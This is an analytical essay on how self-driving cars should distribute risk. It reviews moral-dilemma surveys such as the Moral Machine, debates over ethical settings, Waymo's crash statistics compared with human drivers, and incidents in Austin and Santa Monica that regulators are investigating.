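The best-known result comes from six online surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in *Science* in 2016. As Krügel describes the design, participants read about a self-driving car that is carrying one or two people when 1 to 100 pedestrians suddenly appear in front of it. The car can either kill the pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. Some participants had to imagine themselves or a family member in the car.

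The more pedestrians the car could save, the more strongly participants approved of sacrificing the passengers. Approval was much weaker when they imagined themselves or a relative inside, but it still rose with the number of pedestrians. But they were much less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them. They wanted other people to use cars that minimise deaths, but preferred their own car to protect its passengers at all costs. Bonnefon and his co-authors called this the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles.

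On this basis, *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper, warns that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might increase them, because people would take longer to switch to a safer technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers would kill 100 people a year, cars that put their passengers first would kill 12, and cars that minimise deaths would kill 10. If everybody still switches, the law saves two lives a year. But if it keeps more than about 2.2% of people driving themselves, it causes more deaths than it prevents.

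Nobody knows what that percentage would be. The participants said what they would buy, and most people who answer such surveys have little experience of self-driving cars. Some of the critics Krügel cites expect attitudes to change once people have more experience of them.

### Forty million choices

The same three researchers then helped build the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pictures of unavoidable accidents. In each one, a self-driving car could stay on course or swerve, and the visitor chose who would die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

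The accidents varied by nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. One picture might present a choice between two elderly women crossing legally and a young man crossing on red, so the researchers couldn't tell from a single answer which difference mattered. They separated the factors with conjoint analysis, a statistical method that compares many such choices. The result for each factor is a difference in probability. If people spared a group of young characters 70% of the time and a group of old ones 40% of the time, averaged over everything else in the pictures, the figure for age would be 0.3.

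Three preferences were strong worldwide: for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers also grouped countries by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters:

- **Western:** mainly North America and Europe.
- **Eastern:** Far Eastern, Confucian and Islamic countries.
- **Southern:** mainly Central and South America and the French overseas territories.

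The clusters differed mostly in the strength of their preferences. People in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young, while those in the Southern cluster had a stronger one and a weaker preference for saving humans over animals. Awad and his co-authors concluded that countries within a cluster might be able to agree on rules, but that agreement between clusters could be harder.

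The large number of answers makes these estimates precise, but it doesn't make them representative. Visitors chose to take part and could play as often as they liked. About 2.3 million people made the 40 million decisions, an average of about 17 each. If the people who took part differ from the rest of the population, collecting more answers from the same kind of people won't correct the difference.

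### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine also didn't let people answer that a factor shouldn't matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this affected the results by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions about one factor at a time. Some had to choose which group a car should save, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

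Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Hölzer reports a similar drop for social status, where the share who would save the higher-status person fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

Awad and colleagues replied that the new option was worded too attractively. The first two options described the car as killing somebody, but the third described it only as treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people "indiscriminately". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Equal treatment remained popular, but Awad and colleagues pointed out that its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

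They also had their own unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning not at all. The answers of 585,531 people confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common position was the midpoint. Social status was the only factor on which the slider answers clearly conflicted with the earlier decisions. People had favoured high-status characters in the pictures but said on the slider that status shouldn't count.

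Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier choices, which may have influenced where they left it. Awad and colleagues therefore separately analyzed people who had moved the slider in question, and found the same pattern. That helps, but someone who moved a slider only a little still left it close to an estimate based on the forced choices that Bigman and Gray object to.

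Hölzer adds that Bonnefon has since explained that he included social status in the Moral Machine to show the limits of using such experiments to make policy.

### Did most people want to save the larger group?

Paulo and Kirchmair base much of their 2025 book on one result from Bigman and Gray. They write that even when people could choose equal treatment, 81.6% preferred to save as many lives as possible and only 17.9% preferred equality. Hölzer thinks Paulo and Kirchmair swapped the figures. He reads the supplement to Bigman and Gray's article as showing that 81.6% chose equal treatment in the second study. If he is right, the book's argument loses a central piece of evidence.

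The published articles support Paulo and Kirchmair. Awad and colleagues state that equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many people or few. Bigman and Gray write that the results of their second study differed substantially from those of the first only on whether to spare people who obey the law. If 81.6% had wanted the car to treat large and small groups alike, that would have been another substantial difference. So the 81.6% most likely wanted the car to save more lives.

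### Equal treatment doesn't steer the car

A car that must hit either a man or a woman still needs a way to choose between them if it ignores gender. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore distinguish impartiality, which only excludes certain reasons, from the rule used to make the decision. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, they asked 102 people about three dilemmas and replaced "treat equally" with one of three rules. The car could take no action, pick at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next.

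Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant inaction, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating. The type of victim mattered more, as the table shows.

| Feature the car would ignore | Bigman and Gray's second study | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

When the description of the impartial option included what the car would do, a majority wanted the car to save the child instead of the elderly person. With 102 participants, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the order of the three features is the same in both studies. People seem firmly opposed to cars that consider gender and much more divided about age.

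The popularity of inaction is hard to use in a motion planner, because keeping the wheel straight is one of the actions the planner chooses between. Engineers could treat braking in a straight line as inaction, which would fit Hölzer's proposed default, but the participants didn't vote on that.

### Where people put the car in traffic

In all of these questions, somebody is certain to die. Krügel and Uhl found in their American experiments that judgments changed gradually as the chance of death fell. They then asked people in Germany about ordinary driving, in a survey published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024.

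Krügel and Uhl showed each participant a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could drag the car left or right through 99 positions. The closer the car was to a road user, the more likely it was to hit them, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of an accident was lowest in the middle. Across 29 versions, the researchers varied the number of people in the other vehicles, sometimes replaced one vehicle with a cyclist, and sometimes asked participants to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car.

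In an invented example of the choice they faced, the self-driving car has one passenger, the car on its left has five people, and the car on its right has one. A collision on the left kills six people, and a collision on the right kills two. All figures are per million passes.

| Position | Collisions on the left | Collisions on the right | Passenger's own risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
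| Middle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Further right | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 7.0 |

Moving right causes more collisions but fewer deaths, and it raises the passenger's risk by 15%. A car programmed only to avoid collisions would stay in the middle.

On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people. Each extra person in the fuller vehicle shifted the car only about two positions out of 99, so five people instead of one shifted it eight or nine. This effect was nearly the same whether or not participants imagined themselves as the passenger. Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant. Every collision was fatal, so the cyclist's greater vulnerability can't explain this. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve the extra room because they put other people at less risk.

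To check that people hadn't misunderstood the picture, the researchers ran a follow-up in which 51 participants had to put the car where their own risk was lowest. On average, they placed it almost exactly in the middle. But of the 4,104 people who began the main survey, only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly. The results therefore describe the 44% who understood the task, and they may not represent Germans in general.

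Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, and that this might make the social dilemma less severe. The second conclusion doesn't follow from their German survey, in which they asked people where a car should drive. In 2016, people also gave some moral approval to cars that might sacrifice them, and the conflict appeared when researchers asked what they would buy. Testing whether the dilemma is less severe would require asking people whether they would buy a car that moves to the right.

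### Can an answer become a weight?

In principle, an engineer can infer a weight from the position a participant chooses. Suppose one more step to the right would reduce the chance of a collision with the full car by 1 in a million and increase the chance of a collision with the other car by 2 in a million. If the participant stops where such a step seems neither better nor worse, she counts a collision with the full car as twice as bad as one with the other car.

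The German survey can't supply the weights in the Munich formula, though. Every collision was fatal, so the worst possible harm was the same in all 99 positions, and the answers contain no information about maximin. Participants saw the probabilities as red bars and learned only that the overall risk was very small. Perhaps they would have chosen differently if they had known whether that risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

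The survey does conflict with the formula in one respect. The Munich planner counts a car with five people as a single road user, so under the survey's assumptions, all three of the planner's principles would allow the middle position and none would give a reason to move away from the fuller car. No choice of weights could reproduce what the participants wanted, so engineers would have to change what the planner counts.

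Answers can also reflect concerns that have nothing to do with who gets hurt. In another study, Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe asked 1,138 Americans to choose between two courses of action for a car. In some versions, after a collision on one of the two courses, the car would stop, call the police and record what had happened. This made no difference to the victims, who died either way, but it substantially changed which course people chose. They didn't want a car that could commit a hit-and-run, and many were willing to pay for technology to prevent it. Someone who inferred weights from their choices without knowing this would conclude that they cared less about the people on one side.

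Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgments of a representative sample, as a way to build "aggregate consensus". They refer to Hansson's idea that imposing a risk is acceptable if people agree to it. But averaging people's answers doesn't mean they agree to the result. If half of the participants want the car at position 30 and half at position 70, the average is 50, which nobody chose. And if cyclists are 5% of the sample, their answers will hardly affect how much room cars leave them.

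### One setting for everyone, or a dial in each car?

Public opinion would matter less if each owner could choose the weights. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed this in 2017 with their "ethical knob", a dial that sets how much weight the car gives its passengers' lives compared with other people's. The settings range from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The passenger would make a moral choice much as a human driver does, and would bear responsibility for it. This is close to Millar's answer to his tunnel problem.

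The difficulty is that an owner's setting also affects other people. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the truck, an owner who gave her own risk twice the weight of the cyclist's would keep the car close to the cyclist. That would triple the cyclist's risk at each pass, and the cyclist would have no say in the setting. Germany's rule that a vehicle may not give people outside it lower priority than its occupants seems to exclude settings that favor the occupants when lives are in danger. A dial that only let owners accept more risk for themselves would be easier to defend, although it would also expose any children in the back seat to that risk.

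Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year for one mandatory setting, because they thought free choice would leave everyone worse off. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody acted selfishly. The table gives invented figures for an owner's yearly risk of death, per million.

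| The owner's car | Other cars are impartial | Other cars put their passengers first |
|---|---|---|
| Is impartial | 10 | 16 |
| Puts its passengers first | 8 | 14 |

Whatever other people choose, an owner's risk is 2 in a million lower in a car that puts her first. But if everyone chooses such a car, everyone's risk is 14 in a million, compared with 10 in a million if everyone chose an impartial one. Even people who want only to protect themselves therefore have a reason to vote for a law requiring impartial cars. This would also explain why someone might support a rule for all cars but refuse to buy an impartial car while others remain free to choose, as in the 2016 study.

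This is a good argument for having a common rule, but it doesn't establish which rule to choose. A setting that gave car passengers a risk of 9 and cyclists 12 could also improve on the free-for-all, and so could one that gave both 10. The argument also depends on how much selfish settings increase people's risk. If they hardly increased it, a mandatory setting would have little benefit to weigh against the danger that some people would keep driving themselves.

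### Preferences that shouldn't count

Even if society needs a common rule, a majority might want one that treats some people unjustly. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims. The combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody should conclude from this that people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

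Human rights limit what governments may allow, whatever surveys find. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in securing it. A government that allowed cars to favour women because 87.7% of people preferred it would have to explain to men why their lives get less protection. A better survey might remove that result, as adding an equal-treatment option did for gender, but the rule would be unjust even if the result remained.

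Age is the hard case, because a majority in the 2025 survey wanted to save the child, but Germany's law forbids weighting by personal characteristics. Age arguably differs from gender because everyone is young first and may grow old later, so a rule that favours the young could improve each person's prospects over a whole life. But people who are already old when the rule begins would face greater risk without having benefited from the rule when they were young, which gives them a strong complaint.

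Rights give much less guidance about everyday risk. A ban on discrimination can't determine whether a car should wait two more seconds behind a cyclist or how far it should move away from a truck. Survey results can therefore have more influence on these choices than on choices about age or gender, even though most of the research has been about particular victims.

Paulo and Kirchmair want to combine public opinion with moral theory. According to Hölzer, they adopt Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, a method developed by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane. Researchers first "launder" survey answers by removing those that result from bias or a badly designed question. They then compare the rest with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism, and adjust both until they support a policy.

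Saving the larger group would do well under this method. It remained popular when people could choose equal treatment, and several moral theories support it, at least when nobody is used as a means. Favouring high-status people would fail at the first stage. Hölzer would add a technical test so that policymakers rely only on studies of situations that cars can recognise, which would exclude most questions about personal features.

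The method's weak point is that somebody has to decide which preferences are biased, and people who disagree about the policy will often disagree about that too. If philosophers discard every preference that conflicts with their theories, the survey adds nothing, and if they discard none, the survey alone determines the result.

### Leaving it to politics

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, think that survey researchers and moral philosophers both start from the wrong question. They distinguish what a driver in an emergency should do, considering other people's interests, from what a community should do, given its aims and means. They regard the question about the community, which lawmakers ask, as political, and the rules for self-driving vehicles as an answer to it.

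On this view, survey results are facts that lawmakers should take into account, like the cost of sensors, but lawmakers don't have to follow them. A parliament might aim for as few deaths as possible and decide that protecting pedestrians is the best way to achieve this. It could defend that decision to everyone, because most people walk on some days and ride in cars on others. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would also put all self-driving vehicles in a territory under the same rules, as if they were a single fleet. They reject separate codes for each manufacturer and argue against letting buyers choose how altruistic their cars are.

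They would replace some of the surveys with consensus conferences, in which citizens question experts and deliberate before giving a joint answer. Participants would consider what is good for the community instead of reporting their first reaction to a crash. This format seems better suited to questions about risk, which are hard to answer from a picture. More than half of the people in the German survey failed its control questions, and experts at a conference could explain what one in a million means before anybody had to choose.

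A political procedure still leaves moral questions open. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues judge a policy by how well it serves the community's own aims, and accept that communities may rank those aims differently. If a community cared little about cyclists, a rule that endangered them could count as good politics. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow that people can still criticise such a rule as immoral, but to be protected from it, cyclists would need rights that the majority can't vote away.

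They also leave it to further research to find out what a community's aims are and how it ranks them. An engineer who needs a number for the cyclist's risk needs that ranking in more detail than parliaments usually provide. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles, for example, sets no such number.

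## Is it enough to be safer on average than a human driver?

Lawmakers rarely set a number for the risk to an individual cyclist. Comparing a whole fleet with human drivers is easier, and the German commission took this approach when it made a positive balance of risks a condition for licensing. Showing such a balance requires dividing the fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and comparing the result with the rate for people driving on similar roads. At least one company's fleet has now driven enough miles to make this comparison meaningful.

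### Crashes per mile

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its mileage and crash counts. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 in the same areas.

The table shows who else was involved. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other three from the totals these rates imply.

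| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Only other road users | about 822 | about 158 | 81% |

This fleet doesn't seem to have made vehicle occupants safer at the expense of people outside. If anything, pedestrians and cyclists have gained slightly more than occupants.

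The human figures are estimates. Waymo starts from police reports in the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow.

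A company has an interest in such figures, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, handled unreported crashes differently. They read the incident reports that companies must file with the US government and excluded 78% of the incidents as too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police.

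In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that passed this test. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

The results for cyclists were inconclusive. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected at the human rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. There was only one crash with a pedestrian, and the confidence interval for pedestrians also includes rates above the human rate. A study can show that a fleet crashes less often overall without showing whether cyclists are safer. Waymo's more recent figures cover over five times as many miles and suggest a large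 improvement for cyclists, but they need the same independent check.

Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because its competitors publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. This shows which kinds of crash are unusually common among driverless cars, but not whether those cars crash less often than people do.

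A crash rate per mile also leaves out how many miles a fleet adds to the roads. Waymo's cars have about 18% as many injury crashes per mile as the company expects of human drivers. Injury crashes therefore fall only if more than about 18 of every 100 miles the cars drive replace miles that a person would have driven. They rise if fewer do, which could happen if most passengers would otherwise have taken a train or if the cars often drive empty. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but the break-even point depends on what its trips replace.

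### How many miles without a death?

People care most about deaths, but these are much harder to compare because they are so rare. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. If its true death rate per mile were λ, the probability of such a clean record would be

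P = e^(−λn)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below λ, this probability has to be 5% or less. That requires

n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.00 / 0.000000011 ≈ 272 million miles

Any death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost exactly match the first figure. But its published comparison doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether all those miles were free of deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. It does report 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58.

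The national rate is also a poor match for city taxis. It includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts people killed, whereas a fleet operator counts how many of its own vehicles were in fatal crashes. A collision between two cars that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles. Teoh and colleagues' figures allow a closer comparison, since in the cities they studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. On that measure, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. The 50 million self-driving miles in their study included no fatal crash, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same record.

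A fleet that is only moderately safer than human drivers would also probably fail a test that allowed no deaths. If its death rate were 20% below the national one, it would have about a 9% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. If the rate were 90% below the national one, the chance would be about 74%.

Showing that a fleet is safer for a particular group of road users can take an impractical number of miles. If pedestrians account for one in five road deaths, a fleet would need to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without killing one to show that it kills them less often than human drivers do. By then its engineers will have replaced the software many times. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, which is reasonable for judging the service as a whole but provides little evidence about an update installed last week. The required mileage also changes with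 the human death rate. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, about 252 million miles without a death would have been enough to show that a fleet had a lower overall death rate.

### A lower total with more cyclists killed

Total deaths can fall while cyclists face more danger, as in the earlier example about Germany's rule 2. The table uses invented figures to compare deaths per year with human drivers and with three imagined fleets, in a city where the amount of travel stays the same.

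| | Vehicle occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Fleet B | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fleet C | 42 | 28 | 70 |

All three fleets have a positive balance of risks, and Fleet A's is the best. But someone who walks and cycles everywhere is worse off with Fleet A than with human drivers, so Fleet A fails Hansson's criterion that a system of risk-taking must work to the advantage of each person it exposes. A resident who often travels by car might still prefer Fleet A.

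The German commission's phrase "in equal measure" also excludes Fleet A. If it means equal percentages, it excludes Fleet B too, which halves occupant deaths but cuts pedestrian and cyclist deaths by only a quarter. Fleet C meets the requirement because it cuts both by 30%. But compared with Fleet B, it results in 12 more occupant deaths and only two fewer pedestrian and cyclist deaths, which is a lot of extra deaths to accept for equal percentages. The European expert group's standard, that no category of road user should face more risk than with conventional vehicles, seems more sensible. It excludes only Fleet A, but checking it requires separate figures for each group.

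Current US data only partly show who is injured in crashes involving self-driving vehicles. According to Waymo, the federal reports record the worst injury in each crash but not how many people suffered it. A crash that injures one passenger can therefore look the same as one that injures a passenger and two pedestrians. The type of crash offers some indication, since a collision with a cyclist usually injures the cyclist, but the reports don't show how many people were injured inside and outside the cars.

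### Which human driver?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some critics therefore think it is too easy to beat, as the title of Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association makes the opposite complaint, that people expect self-driving vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record.

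Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare a self-driving fleet with either the average driver or a careful one. The first comparison shows what would happen if the fleet replaced driving as it is now. The second shows whether the fleet meets the standard people could reasonably expect from anyone on the road. The two can lead to different verdicts. Suppose impaired and distracted driving makes up 5% of all miles but accounts for 30% of crashes. The remaining drivers then have a crash rate about 26% below the average, so a fleet with a crash rate 20% below the average would still crash more often per mile than they do.

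The comparison also depends on which car the human drives, because newer cars can brake automatically. Hölzer cites road safety researchers who think that a human driver with good assistance technology could, under certain conditions, be as safe as a fully automated car. Waymo reports that, in an insurance study covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Newer cars reduced Waymo's advantage only slightly, but the study compared insurance claims, and future assistance systems could be better than the ones in those cars.

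Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison than the average human driver. It requires the government to draw up safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim would exclude a fleet that only outperformed drunk drivers, and the second is close to a positive balance of risks. Neither aim covers how the remaining risk should be divided among road users.

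UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, applies a similar idea to single events. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The regulation's guidance uses a model of a competent and careful driver to determine which collisions were preventable. A fleet with an excellent average safety record could fail this test by causing one crash that such a driver would have avoided.

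In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Waymo describes its goal in similar language, as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Before it releases new software, it lists possible hazards, sets a criterion for each, and gathers evidence that the software meets it. It treats its crash statistics as a later check on this process and says they aren't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Waymo is right to set the criteria first, but this approach leaves the company to decide what "unreasonable" means until a regulator objects.

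School buses show why a good average safety record can't settle the matter. Drivers in Texas must stop for a bus that is loading or unloading children. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin drove past one, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports that six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus and that no crash occurred.

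The incident therefore adds nothing to Waymo's crash rate, although the car broke a rule that protects children. Waymo had already issued a software recall to stop this behaviour. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully in place, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether it had worked. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so the car did no worse than they did, but it clearly did worse than a careful and competent driver would have.

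### What companies disclose

A regulator who wanted to know how a fleet distributes risk could ask the company what its planner does, but companies have published little about this. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 documents from 29 companies with permits to test self-driving vehicles in California. They looked for 21 ethical issues. In these documents, more companies mentioned safety and cybersecurity than any other issue, and none mentioned fairness, non-discrimination or justice. No document discussed a trolley case, although more than half of the 238 academic articles in the same review did.

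These documents were written for investors, customers and regulators, and Martinho and colleagues left out blog posts and web pages, so companies may have said more elsewhere. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to stating its priorities. It wrote that if a collision were unavoidable, its vehicle could put the safety of people and occupied vehicles before that of its cargo. Few people would object to that, but the choice is harder for a company whose vehicles carry passengers.

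Some of the documents are more informative about ordinary driving. General Motors described software that marks an area as unknown when something blocks the view, and then drives more cautiously. According to a document on Mobileye's safety model, a car should pass an obstruction slowly enough to avoid hitting a child who emerges from behind the obstruction. These are rules about distributing risk, since passengers lose time to protect people the car can't see, though neither company presented them that way.

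Waymo's current figures are an advance because they show separately how often its cars injure pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo also counts the worst injury to anyone in a crash, partly so that the results don't focus on its own passengers. But these figures measure outcomes, and nobody can work out from seven pedestrian crashes how many seconds Waymo's planner will delay a car to lower a pedestrian's risk.

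### A child crossing in Santa Monica

One of Waymo's pedestrian collisions happened in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video and does not yet name a probable cause. The car had dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and turned left into 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, passing between it and a large SUV.

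The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still hit the child, who fell and then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Federal officials put the speed at impact below 6 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

There was no dilemma once the girl was visible, because braking was the obvious response. The car braked hard enough to lose about two thirds of its speed. The choices that mattered came earlier, when the planner set a speed for passing a line of stopped vehicles outside a school as children were arriving.

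A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much the speed mattered. In the braking formula used earlier, v² falls by the same amount over a given distance whatever the starting speed, here by about 17² − 6² = 253. If the car had started braking at the same point and at the same rate, its speed on reaching the girl would have been:

| Speed before braking | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
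| 25 mph, the limit at that point | about 19 mph |
| 17 mph, the actual speed | about 6 mph |
| 15 mph, the limit until 40 feet earlier | The car stops in time |

The calculation ignores that a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out, but it still supports both sides of the argument about Waymo. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco initiative on self-driving vehicles, points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt her much more. A driver doing the legal 25 mph could have hit her at three times the speed that the Waymo did, though one who had kept to 15 mph for another few seconds might not have hit her at all.

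Slowing from 17 to 15 mph would have added less than two seconds over the next 100 metres. The car was empty, so braking would not have delayed or endangered a passenger, and the burden would have fallen only on the company and any traffic behind. A planner like the Munich one, which calculates risk only for people it has detected, would have had no reason to slow down before she appeared, whereas the rule in the Mobileye document would have provided one.

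The regulator is asking about the same choices. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given how close it was to the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A fleet average can't show whether it did. The crash is presumably one of the seven in Waymo's table, where human drivers would have had 93, but the car may still have been going too fast.
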